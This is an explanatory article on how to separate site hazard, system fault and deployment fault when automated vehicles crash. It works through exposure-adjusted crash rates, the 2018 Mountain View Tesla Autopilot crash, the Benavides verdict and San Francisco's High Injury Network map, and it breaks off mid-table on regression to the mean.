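# Separating environmental hazard from system fault when automated systems fail at dangerous sites

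## What it means to blame the place or the system

Automated systems sometimes fail in places where people also come to harm. A driverless car may crash at an intersection where human drivers have often crashed, or a software agent may fail in a badly built test environment. Anyone judging such a failure must work out how much the system, the place, and whoever decided to run the system there each contributed. The answer affects the remedy, since rebuilding an intersection doesn't fix bad software. Most of the evidence on how to separate these causes comes from automated driving, because governments have counted crashes by human drivers for decades and American companies must now report crashes of automated vehicles.

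An invented case helps to fix the terms. A robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel) turns left at a busy intersection and collides with an oncoming car. Its passenger breaks a wrist. Residents tell a reporter that somebody crashes there every month, and the police records bear them out: 12 crashes in the past year, all between human drivers. The company says that the intersection is dangerous. Its critics say that a machine sold as safer than people ought to manage a left turn. Both could be right, because the report of the crash raises four separate questions:

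- Did the system cause the harm?
- Did the system fall below a standard?
- Does the system crash more often than others do at the same place?
- Should the system have been there at all?

The residents' evidence bears on *site hazard*, the risk a place poses to any competent user through its layout, traffic, weather or state of repair. The critics allege a *system fault*, meaning behaviour of the automated system that falls short of a stated standard and contributes to harm. The standard has to be stated in advance, because otherwise anyone can pick one after the event. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was still working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. An American investigator may therefore have to borrow a standard from traffic law, from the company's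 own specifications, or from what a careful human would have done.

A *deployment fault* lies with the operator, who decided to run the system in conditions it could not handle. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which its developers intend it to operate. Suppose the robotaxi's developers had ruled out left turns across fast traffic, and the company sent cars to make them anyway. The company would be to blame even if the software did everything its developers promised.

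In the question about rates, *exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or entries into the intersection. A *human baseline* is the crash rate of human drivers used for comparison.

### Why a count of crashes cannot settle it

A simple model ties these terms together:

**expected crashes = exposure × site rate × driver factor**

The site rate is how often a typical human driver crashes per entry into the intersection. The driver factor is the crash rate of a given driver, human or machine, at that intersection divided by the site rate. A factor of 1 means the driver crashes as often as a typical human, and 0.5 means half as often.

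Say that vehicles enter the invented intersection 8 million times a year, and that each of the 12 crashes involved two of them. Then 24 vehicles crashed, and the site rate is 3 per million entries. (It has to be vehicles and not crashes, because a robotaxi company's tally goes up each time one of its own vehicles crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, list several published comparisons that got this wrong. The average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.78 vehicles, so the mistake makes human drivers look a good deal safer than they are.)

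The robotaxi fleet made 200,000 of those entries. At a driver factor of 1, the model predicts 0.6 crashes in the year, and the fleet had one. Dividing 1 by 0.6 gives a driver factor of about 1.7, but one crash is too few for that estimate to mean much. If crashes arrive at random, a fleet exactly as good as people would have at least one crash in 45% of such years, compared with 26% for a fleet that crashes half as often as people and 70% for one that crashes twice as often.

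More data from the same robotaxis at the same intersection would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would not separate the site rate from the driver factor. If the fleet grew to a million entries a year and had 6 crashes, that count would still give only the product of the two. It would fit a site rate of 3 and a driver factor of 2, but also a site rate of 12 and a driver factor of 0.5, which describes an excellent driver at a very dangerous intersection. The site rate has to come from another source, and the obvious one is the record of human drivers at the same intersection.

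Police records put the site rate at 3, but they miss many minor crashes. Scanlon and colleagues use a federal estimate that about 60% of crashes with only property damage never reach the police. If all 12 recorded crashes were of that kind, the true site rate would be nearer 7.5, and the fleet's driver factor would drop from 2 to 0.8. The same robotaxi driving would then rate as slightly better than human driving instead of twice as bad.

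Crash rates vary enough between real sites for this to matter. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, calculated how often human-driven passenger vehicles were in injury crashes on surface streets in 2022, correcting for unreported crashes. The rate was 5.82 per million miles in San Francisco, 2.26 in Los Angeles and 1.76 nationally. An imaginary system with 3 such crashes per million miles would have crashed about half as often as local drivers if it drove in San Francisco, but a third more often if it drove in Los Angeles. Compared only with the national figure, it would seem 70% worse than human drivers wherever it drove. Even a county figure is coarse, because it combines San Francisco's most dangerous streets with its quietest. Waymo tries to make a finer comparison by matching its human baseline for place and time.

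### Levels of automation and the federal crash reports

A US federal order is one public source of raw counts, and its terms depend on how much of the driving the machine does. The engineering society SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the whole driving task, usually only within the limited conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain), and is called an *automated driving system*, or ADS. Driverless robotaxis are at Level 4, where no human has to watch the road or be ready to step in.

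Who may be at fault in a crash depends on the level of driving automation. At Level 2, the human driver may be at fault. For an automated driving system (ADS), SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes avoiding and mitigating crashes part of the system's own function. A robotaxi company is therefore responsible for how its system handles a difficult intersection inside the operational design domain.

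The *Standing General Order* (SGO) of 2021, since amended three times, requires named companies to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It applies when an ADS or a Level 2 system was in use at the time of the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026. They have five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

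The reporting requirement is deliberately broad. Even a vehicle that touched nothing counts as involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to someone else's collision, and a company must report an allegation even if it has not checked the allegation or disagrees with it. This makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, but it means that an entry in the database does not establish what caused the crash.

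The database also lacks the other terms of the model. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies do not have to submit their mileage and that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. Several commenters asked for more data in 2026, but NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage or site details such as signal timing. It explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning mechanism and not a basis for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The form does include a question about whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, which bears directly on whether it should have been there, though companies can ask to keep the answer confidential.

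So the SGO supplies the left-hand side of the equation and little of the right. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that incident counts in general "combine system behavior with deployment scale and operating conditions" when there is no model of exposure. They object to people using such data to rank systems, but do not want regulators to stop collecting it.

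### When both causes are real

Rates compare groups of crashes. For a single crash, the usual tool is the *but-for test*, which checks whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a job discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. In the Court's example, one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, and each failure can be a but-for cause of the collision. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, such a cause need not be the sole cause or even a primary one.

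The robotaxi's left turn could easily work the same way. Suppose a hedge hides oncoming cars until late, and the software is slow to abandon a turn once it has begun. Either trimming the hedge or fixing the software would be enough for the robotaxi to stop in time. Both factors therefore pass the test, and it doesn't help to ask which one was the "real" cause.

The same thing happens with rates. The table gives crashes per million entries for four combinations of site and system. The numbers are invented. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses them to show how smoking and alcohol jointly cause cancer, and here they represent crash rates.

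| | Sound system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe site** | 1 | 4 |
| **Hazardous site** | 3 | 12 |

The hazard triples the crash rate and the fault quadruples it, consistent with the multiplicative model. The faulty system at the hazardous site has 12 crashes. Repairing the system would reduce the rate to 3, so the fault accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. Repairing the site instead would reduce the rate to 4, so the hazard accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

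The arithmetic is correct. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 crashes would happen anyway, 2 need only the hazard, 3 need only the fault, and 6 need both. Those 6 count toward both the hazard's share and the fault's, because either repair would prevent them. A company that said "bad intersections cause 67% of our crashes, so our software can be responsible for 33% at most" would be repeating an error that Rothman and Greenland describe from the 1970s. Government scientists had estimated that work exposures cause as much as 40% of cancers. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and other causes, and objected that less than 40% was left. The estimate may well have been too high, but the objection was invalid, because the sum of the shares of different causes has no upper limit.

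Rothman and Greenland also retell an old example about certain chickens, which get yellow legs if they have the right genes *and* eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the colour is genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain but varies the feed, attributes it to diet. The same thing can happen with robotaxi crashes, because people who report their data honestly still tend to blame whatever varied in it. A company that runs one version of its software across a whole city will see crashes vary from intersection to intersection and will tend to blame the intersections, while a regulator who compares several companies at one intersection will tend to blame the software.

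However, the split of the 12 crashes assumes that neither factor ever prevents a crash and that no crash has two complete causes at once. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use a two-person example to show how little rates reveal about individuals. The same reasoning applies to two robotaxi trips. Suppose the first trip ends in a crash if the site is hazardous *or* the system is faulty, and the second only if both are true. Either factor alone then produces one crash in two trips, and both together produce two. But the rates would be the same if the first crash depended only on the site and the second only on the system, so that neither crash needed both factors. From the rates, we can estimate how many crashes a repair would prevent on average, but not which ones.

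The but-for test has its own weakness, which is that it can miss both causes when either one would have been enough to produce the accident. For example, an overgrown tree might hide a stop sign from a robotaxi whose software misreads that type of sign as an advertisement. The robotaxi drives through and hits someone. Cutting back the tree alone wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the software would still have misread the sign, and fixing the software alone wouldn't have helped, because the tree would still have hidden it. Changing one thing at a time therefore wrongly rules out both causes. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that such redundancy can make a true cause look like no cause at all. An investigator who suspects it has to ask what would have happened with *both* problems gone.

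### Causes of the crash, causes of the injury, and fault in law

The result of the test also depends on which outcome it is applied to. Suppose the oncoming car in the invented case was going well over the speed limit, and at a legal speed the two vehicles would still have collided, but too gently to break a wrist. The speeding then caused the broken wrist but not the crash. A road can also make a crash worse without causing it, for example when a worn-out barrier turns a minor collision into a fatal one.

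The site rate must therefore also specify an outcome, because how dangerous a place is depends on which outcome is counted, even before robotaxis operate there. In Scanlon and colleagues' data, San Francisco's rate was 3.3 times the national rate for injury crashes but 2.2 times for fatal crashes, though the fatal figure is shaky because it rests on only 34 vehicles.

Legal fault is a further step, and the test for it varies by field of law. In the discrimination cases before the U.S. Supreme Court, one but-for cause was enough for liability, whatever else had contributed. Injury suits often depend on a "proximate" cause, meaning one more directly connected to the harm. A site can be excluded from legal fault at this stage, as in a 2012 Georgia case summarized in Midpage's *Bennett v. Georgia Department of Transportation*. Two people hurt at a rural intersection sued the state, and their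 expert testified that the intersection's design was defective and that a traffic light would have been better. But the driver who hit them had gone through clearly posted stop signs and flashing red lights, and the appeals court found no dispute over proximate cause for a jury to decide. The ruling settled the state's liability but not whether a traffic light would prevent another crash there, which an engineer would want to know.

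## Mountain View, 2018: a Tesla on Autopilot hits a barrier that others had hit before

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a freeway in Mountain View, California, and ran into the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, a 38-year-old Apple engineer named Walter Huang, died of his injuries. Tesla's Autopilot was steering at the time. Other drivers had already hit the same barrier. One of them had crushed its crash cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates serious accidents, spent almost two years on the case, so there is unusually good evidence about the place, the system and the driver.

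Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so Huang had to watch the road the whole time. It combined cruise control that kept its distance from the vehicle ahead with *Autosteer*, which kept the car between the lane lines.

### The crash, second by second

Highway 101 has six southbound lanes at this point. The leftmost is a carpool lane that exits to State Route 85. Huang was in the carpool lane next to it, which stays on 101. Where the two lanes split, white lines enclose a widening triangle of pavement that engineers call a *gore*, where driving is illegal. The barrier stood at the far end of the gore, with the crash cushion in front.

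The board reconstructed the last ten seconds from data stored in the car. Most of the table comes from the board's press release, as reprinted in ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations*. The detail about the lane lines comes from GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | The Tesla followed another vehicle at about 65 mph, 83 feet behind it. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph. |
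| 5.9 | Autosteer began to steer left toward the gore, 560 feet from the cushion. From then on, the car detected no hands on the wheel. |
| 3.9 | The cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to speed up from 61.9 mph. |
| 3.5 | Having lost the lane lines, Autosteer picked up the gore's own border lines, with the car nearly centred between them. |
| 0 | The Tesla hit the cushion at 70.8 mph. |

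In effect, Autosteer treated the gore as a lane. The car gave no collision warning, its automatic emergency braking did not activate, and Huang neither braked nor steered. The impact tore off the front of the car, which then collided with two other vehicles and caught fire. Bystanders pulled Huang out before the flames reached him, but he died of blunt-force injuries.

The driver had been using Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes. According to the board's preliminary report (AI Incident Database, *HWY18FH011 Preliminary*, 2018), the car had alerted him three times to put his hands on the wheel, but all three alerts came more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute, the car detected his hands for a total of 34 seconds. A game was active on his phone, but Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature* quotes the board's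 caution that the phone's logs could not show whether he was holding it or how absorbed he was in the game at the moment of the crash.

### The record of the exit

According to NTSB's *Addressing Systemic Problems Related to the Timely Repair of Traffic Safety Hardware* (2019), vehicles hit the cushion at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash and again two months after it, on 20 May 2018. Caltrans, the state transportation department, had repaired it more than twice as often as the cushion at any other left exit in its District 4, which covers the nine counties around San Francisco Bay.

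This is good evidence that the exit was hazardous for people, though repairs are a count and not a rate. (Statisticians who look for dangerous sites correct for traffic, and for luck.)

The exit was also dangerous because the cushion was often out of order. Caltrans's manual allows one week for repairs. When one of the five earlier strikes killed someone on 14 November 2015, the cushion had been disabled for more than 45 days by a previous collision, and Caltrans did not replace it until 23 December. After another strike in January 2017, the repair took until April.

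A Toyota Prius hit the cushion late on the evening of 12 March 2018. The California Highway Patrol attended but did not tell Caltrans about the damage, although its agreements with the department required it to. Two Caltrans workers on patrol noticed the damage on 20 March, and their supervisor had them put out cones and a barricade. He had no spare cushion, his crew had storm duty for the next two days, and he needed his superiors' permission to take a cushion that another depot had set aside for other sites. Huang crashed on 23 March, when the supervisor and his crew were off work. The new cushion went in on 26 March.

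Caltrans finished the repair six days after its workers found the damage, within its one-week deadline, but two weeks after the Prius crash. A repair within a week of that crash would have been finished by 19 March, four days before Huang arrived. The highway patrol's failure to report the damage therefore mattered a great deal here, even though NTSB found no other such lapse in three years of records. Caltrans's delays were the recurring problem. The department had also missed steps that its own policy required, such as having contractors on call for repairs.

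### The Prius and the Tesla

The two crashes in March 2018 come close to a natural experiment on the cushion's effect. The Prius entered the same gore and hit the same cushion at over 75 mph, slightly faster than the Tesla, but the cushion was in working order. The Prius's 31-year-old driver survived with a broken finger and a small tear in the inner lining of his aorta, the body's main artery.

A crash cushion gives a vehicle more distance in which to stop. This one was designed to telescope backwards on impact while a hydraulic cylinder and cables resisted the motion, so once it had collapsed it could add little stopping distance. If a car stops from speed *v* over a distance *d*, its average deceleration is *v*²/2*d*, so making the distance five times as long cuts the average force to a fifth. To take two illustrative distances, a car stopping from 71 mph would decelerate at an average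 of about 51 times the acceleration of gravity over 1 metre, and about 10 times over 5 metres.

With only two crashes, there is a lot that the comparison doesn't hold fixed. A Model X is much heavier than a Prius, so even a working cushion would have had more energy to absorb. The Tesla also went on to collide with two other vehicles. However, the board did not rely on the injuries alone. Its investigators downloaded the Prius's crash recorder and found that the forces on its driver were much lower than those on Huang, because the car took longer to stop. The 2015 death points the same way. From March 2015 to March 2018 two people are known to have died at this cushion, and both hit it when it was out of order. (It would help to know how many of the survivors hit it in working order, besides the Prius driver.)

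The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reported the board's conclusion that Huang would probably have lived if Caltrans had repaired the cushion. That seems right on this evidence, so Tesla was justified in saying, within days, that the crash was so severe because the cushion had already been crushed.

The cushion's condition could not have caused the Tesla to enter the gore, because the car was still 560 feet from the cushion when Autosteer began to steer left. The Tesla would have crashed even if the cushion had been new.

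### "People crash there too"

The earlier strikes seem more relevant to the steering, since each of those vehicles also left its lane. A defender of Autopilot could argue that the exit, rather than the software, explains the crash, because people crash there too. To test that, we would need to know how many vehicles passed the gore safely with and without Autopilot.

The board's 2019 report has no count of how often human drivers passed the site. Tesla gave a figure for Autopilot in a statement four days after the crash. According to a summary by the electric-car news site Electrek, the company said that Tesla owners had driven this stretch on Autopilot roughly 85,000 times since 2015, with no accident that it knew of.

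Autopilot seems far worse than human drivers at this exit if we compare crashes per pass, though the comparison may be misleading. By the figure Tesla offered in its own defence, Huang's crash was one in about 85,000 passes. If human drivers were responsible for all five earlier strikes, they would have matched that rate by making only 425,000 passes in three years, or about 390 a day. A busy freeway lane carries that many vehicles in less than half an hour.

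But this calculation is unfair to Tesla, since we chose this exit because an Autopilot crash happened there. Suppose there were 1,000 similar exits, each with 85,000 Autopilot passes and a true risk of one crash in 4 million passes. About 21 crashes would happen, mostly at different exits. Dividing crashes by passes at each of those exits would give a risk of one in 85,000, which is 47 times too high.

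Tesla's figure also overstates Autopilot's safety, because it counts every pass without a crash as safe, even if the driver had to correct the steering. Huang had already had such a pass. GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* describes a trip on 27 February 2018, at almost the same time of day, when Autosteer turned the wheel 6 degrees toward this gore. Two seconds later the wheel turned 1.3 degrees the other way. The car detected Huang's hands on the wheel that time, and he stayed out of the gore. Presumably that trip is one of the 85,000. We don't know how often Autosteer would have gone wrong there without a driver to correct it, or how often people go wrong there.

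Even accurate rates would not show whether the Tesla and the human drivers left their lanes for the same reason. A tired driver may drift into a gore, and one who notices the exit late may cut across it. Autosteer lost track of one set of lane lines and followed another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, thought the layout might be difficult for both people and Autopilot. Its manager of active safety testing, David Aylor, said in *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) that road splits "can be tricky to maneuver" for people and that Autopilot had proved no better at avoiding the same mistakes.

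It is more useful to check how the same system performs elsewhere. IIHS drove a Tesla Model S on public roads and found signs that Autopilot misread lane markings and pavement seams where a highway divides. Another Model S on Autopilot had hit a lane divider in Hayward, across the bay, in September 2017, and a driver near Chicago had filmed his own Tesla heading for a barrier at a split. These are anecdotes, with no count of how many splits Autopilot drove through in total, and IIHS engineers saw similar problems in other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. Still, the anecdotes suggest that Autopilot had a general weakness at highway splits, which the crash history of one exit could not reveal or excuse.

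Huang had told his wife and a friend that the car tended to steer toward the barrier at his exit, according to Palo Alto Online's *New documents show man killed in fiery Tesla crash reported problems* (2020). Two weeks before the crash, he took the car to a Tesla service centre and complained about its navigation and cruise control. The adviser could not reproduce the fault and did not remember whether Huang had mentioned the exit.

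### The safety board's list of causes

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* sets out the conclusions the board announced in February 2020. They separate the causes of the crash from those of the injury.

| Finding | Whose part | Role in the board's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations" | Tesla | Probable cause of the crash |
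| The driver did not respond, because of distraction (probably by the game) and overreliance on Autopilot | Huang | Probable cause of the crash |
| The car monitored the driver's engagement ineffectively | Tesla | Contributed to the crash |
| Nobody reported the damage to the cushion | Highway patrol | Contributed to the severity of the injuries |
| Repairs were slow for systemic reasons | Caltrans | Contributed to the severity of the injuries |

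The site appears only in the rows about severity. Despite the earlier strikes, the board did not name the exit's layout or markings as a cause of the crash. It does name such causes when it thinks the evidence supports them. In January 2016, a Greyhound bus hit another cushion on Highway 101, in San Jose, and two passengers died. It was dark and raining, the markings were worn or missing, and the driver had mistaken the gore for his exit lane. Metro Magazine reported that the board blamed that crash on the state's failure to provide adequate markings and guidance. The bus driver's mistake resembles Autosteer's, which the board attributed to the system rather than the road.

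Whether "system limitations" amount to a system fault depends on the standard. The technology writer Brad Templeton notes in 4brad's *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB* that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect a barrier like this one, so in that respect it performed as designed. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith makes a related concession in *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018), an essay otherwise critical of Tesla, writing that the promise of a Level 2 system is only that it "will work unless and until it does not". By that standard, almost nothing Autopilot did could count as a fault. Autosteer did fail, though, if it is judged by its sole purpose, which was to keep the car in its lane on a freeway.

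The case for a deployment fault is weaker. As Templeton notes, the crash happened on a major highway close to Tesla's headquarters, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. The board did worry that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, and listed this among the safety issues in the investigation.

Tesla blamed Huang, saying that the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention, because he had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view, as ABC30's *Tesla says autopilot was on during deadly Mountain View crash* reported. The claim is plausible, since Huang was paying attention on the trip of 27 February and caught the same error. But it shows only that the crash would not have happened without his inattention, and it would not have happened without Autosteer's left turn either. Smith objects to inferring that the driver was at fault "and therefore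 Tesla was not". He argues that carmakers can foresee inattentive drivers, and that a company that depends on drivers' attention should look for better ways to keep it. He mentions General Motors' system, which tracks the position of the driver's head, while Tesla's measured only the turning force of hands on the wheel.

It is also unclear how far the driver's failure was separate from the car's. The board thought that weak monitoring had made it easier for Huang to become complacent. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from CIEHF, the British professional body for human factors, goes further. It questions whether "distraction" is the right word, because a distracted person is pulled away from a task, whereas Huang seems to have stopped supervising by choice. It also disputes the board's view that his familiarity with the car played no part. The better an automated system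 works, the less reason its user has to keep watching, so months of good performance may have led him to trust it too much. Templeton raises a difficulty with this explanation, which is that Huang had seen Autopilot fail at this exit, so it is odd that he would play a game while passing it. Nobody can know why he did, but perhaps having caught the error before made him confident that he would catch it again.

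### A jury's percentages

The board did not say how much each cause contributed to the crash. It investigates to prevent future accidents, so it only needs to know that a factor mattered and that somebody could fix it. It made nine new recommendations in this case, ranging from emergency-brake tests to phones that lock out distracting functions in a moving vehicle. It had already told California to guarantee timely repairs.

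A jury in a damages suit often has to divide the damages into shares that add up to 100%. Huang's family sued both Tesla and Caltrans, but Tesla settled with the family in April 2024, before a jury could assign any shares. The best-known Autopilot case in which a jury did so is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

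In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The total, $42.6 million, is 33% of the jury's valuation of the whole loss, roughly $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

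The 33% is a share of the responsibility that jurors assigned for one crash, not the share of such crashes that a better Autopilot would prevent. An improvement to the car might have prevented this crash altogether, as might a driver who wasn't using his phone.

In the Mountain View crash, Huang would have lived if Autosteer had stayed in its lane. He would very probably have lived if he had been watching the road, and probably if the crash cushion had been working. Each of the three repairs would have prevented most or all of the harm, so the calculation that gave 142% for the invented intersection would give nearly 300% here. A jury would have had to shrink these shares to total 100%, and a juror who thought worse of Caltrans would have had to take points away from Tesla or Huang, although nothing about the car or its driver had changed. An engineer who used the jury's shares to decide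 what needed fixing would underrate all three repairs.

How a jury divides responsibility also depends on who is on the verdict form. The board could name the highway patrol whether or not anyone had sued it, but in *Benavides* the jury divided responsibility only between the driver and the carmaker.

Punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes in *Benavides*. They depend on how badly the company behaved and have little to do with the percentages of fault. They are now a main point of dispute. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several groups filed briefs on its side in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury which held the driver primarily responsible had no legal basis for punishing Tesla so heavily. The attorneys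 general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's 33% share of fault would matter under that limit, because three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is about $128 million, while three times the full amount is more than the jury awarded.

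The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, raises an objection closer to system fault. According to the Chamber's summary of its brief, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the verdict would expand product liability law by giving carmakers a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

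## San Francisco's most dangerous streets: how a hotspot is identified and what it says about a robotaxi crash

The Mountain View barrier had a bad crash record, but nobody knew how many drivers had passed it safely or how much of the record was bad luck. San Francisco has an official map of its most dangerous streets, and robotaxis drive on many of them. After a robotaxi crash in the city, anyone can check whether the street is on the map.

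Engineers call a site a *hotspot* when its long-run expected crash frequency is high compared with similar sites. The city's map is close to a list of hotspots, but the differences matter when someone uses the map to excuse or blame a robotaxi.

### How the city draws the map

The current version of the map, called the *High Injury Network*, came out in March 2026 and covers injuries from 2020 to 2024. According to San Francisco Department of Public Health's *2024 High Injury Network (HIN) map*, analysts combine police crash records, the trauma registry of Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, state death records and ambulance data. They link the records so that a pedestrian who appears in both a police report and the hospital registry is counted once. According to DataSF's *2024 High Injury Network*, the entry in the city's open data catalogue, analysts take the circumstances of the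 crash from the police record and the severity of the injury from the hospital's assessment. If the police have no record of a patient, analysts use the ambulance's pick-up point as the location.

The analysts then divide the streets into stretches at least a quarter of a mile long and count the people killed or severely injured on each. A stretch goes on the map if that count is 10 or more per mile over the five years. Finally, they trim any end of a street that runs more than 500 feet past the last severe injury.

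The result is a short list of streets with most of the harm. SFMTA's *The New High Injury Network Map Helps Guide Us* (2026), from the city's transport agency, puts 74% of serious injuries and deaths on 13% of the streets. (The agency gives the threshold as 10 people, without "per mile", and so does Axios' *Where SF's most life-threatening crashes are happening*. The omission matters, because a quarter-mile stretch needs only three victims in five years to qualify.)

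The threshold is a choice about where to spend money. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Vision Zero High Injury Network* (2022), the method report for the previous map, compares thresholds of 20 and 10 per mile. The higher threshold would have selected 4% of street miles, with 38% of the severe and fatal injuries. The lower one selected 13% of street miles, with 70% of those injuries, which the city's advisers considered a good balance. Staff then checked whether some stretches had qualified because of a single bad intersection, and removed two from the map by hand.

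The map's main limitation for investigating a robotaxi crash is that it grades streets, not intersections. The department withholds severe injury counts for single intersections to protect patients' privacy. Under the 2022 method, an injury at an intersection also counted only toward the street on which the person most at fault had been travelling. Investigators usually have to rely on police reports for the record of a single intersection.

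### What police records miss

The hospital data make a large difference to the count. The San Francisco Department of Public Health counted 2,627 people killed or severely injured from 2017 to 2021, including 596 hospital patients (23%) whom analysts could not match to a police report. Another police force may have handled some of those crashes, or the report may have lacked key details. Cyclists were overrepresented among the unmatched patients, making up 28% of them but only 14% of the patients in both police and hospital records.

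Officers also misjudge injuries, because they rely mainly on what they can see at the scene. Among people in both sets of records, officers had rated 1,165 as severely injured. Hospital staff found that 406 of them were not. They also found severe injuries in another 973 people whom officers had rated as less badly hurt.

Less serious crashes are even easier to miss. Pande, Majumdar and Kantorowski (2026), in *Equitable Estimation of Accurate High Injury Networks (HINs) for Vulnerable Road Users*, compared 911 calls about collisions in San Francisco from April to July 2025 with the city's database of injury crashes. They could match only 48% of the calls overall, 41% in the Bayview police district and 60% in the Mission.

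These numbers probably exaggerate what the police miss. Nobody verifies a 911 call, and a crash that hurt no one doesn't belong in a database of injuries. However, even among calls classed as more serious, only 50% had a match. The differences between districts can also distort comparisons between places. If two intersections each had 100 real crashes and the police recorded them at these rates, the one in the Mission would show 60 and the one in Bayview 41, so the Mission intersection would look almost 50% more dangerous.

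As in the invented case at the start, every human crash that the police miss makes a robotaxi fleet look worse by comparison.

### Count, density and rate

Suppose the records were complete. We would still have to decide what "most dangerous" means. The table compares three invented streets over five years.

| | Long avenue | Downtown street | Side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (miles) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
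| Vehicles per day | 30,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| People killed or severely injured | 24 | 10 | 4 |
| Per mile of street | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Per 100 million vehicle miles | 22 | 27 | 88 |

The long avenue has the highest count, the downtown street has the highest density, and the side street has by far the highest rate. San Francisco uses density, so its map would include the avenue and the downtown street but leave out the side street, where each mile of driving is about four times as likely to end in a severe injury as on the avenue.

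Density is a sensible measure for a city that wants to prevent as many injuries as it can with a limited budget, but to judge a driver we need the rate. The department's 2022 report states that the network is "not an assessment of whether a street or a particular location is dangerous". If a robotaxi company pointed out that its car had crashed on the High Injury Network, that would show that many people get hurt on that street, which may be only because many people use it.

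The map is also based only on deaths and severe injuries, which most robotaxi crashes do not cause. The 2022 network contained 68% of those deaths and severe injuries but only 61% of all police-recorded injuries, so it is a somewhat weaker guide to where ordinary crashes happen.

Crash rates can also be misleading, because dividing crashes by traffic assumes that twice the traffic brings twice the crashes. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the Federal Highway Administration, points out that the relationship is often nonlinear. If crashes rise more slowly than traffic, sites with little traffic will have high rates even when nothing is wrong with them. Engineers therefore fit a *safety performance function*, an equation that predicts the number of crashes at a given kind of site from its traffic, and check whether a particular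 site has more or fewer crashes than predicted.

### Why the worst sites improve on their own

Crashes are rare at any one site, so luck has a large effect on the count. An agency that picks the sites with the highest counts will pick some that are dangerous and some that were just unlucky. At the unlucky sites, the count usually falls afterward even if nobody changes the road, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

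Srinivasan and colleagues illustrate it with 1,942 rural intersections in California, all with four arms and stop signs. They grouped them by how many crashes each had in 2000–2003, then looked at their crashes over the next four years.

| Crashes per site, 2000–2003 | Number of sites | Average, 2000–2003 | Average, 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 39 | 15 | 32.9 | 22.5 |
| 10 to 14 | 112 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
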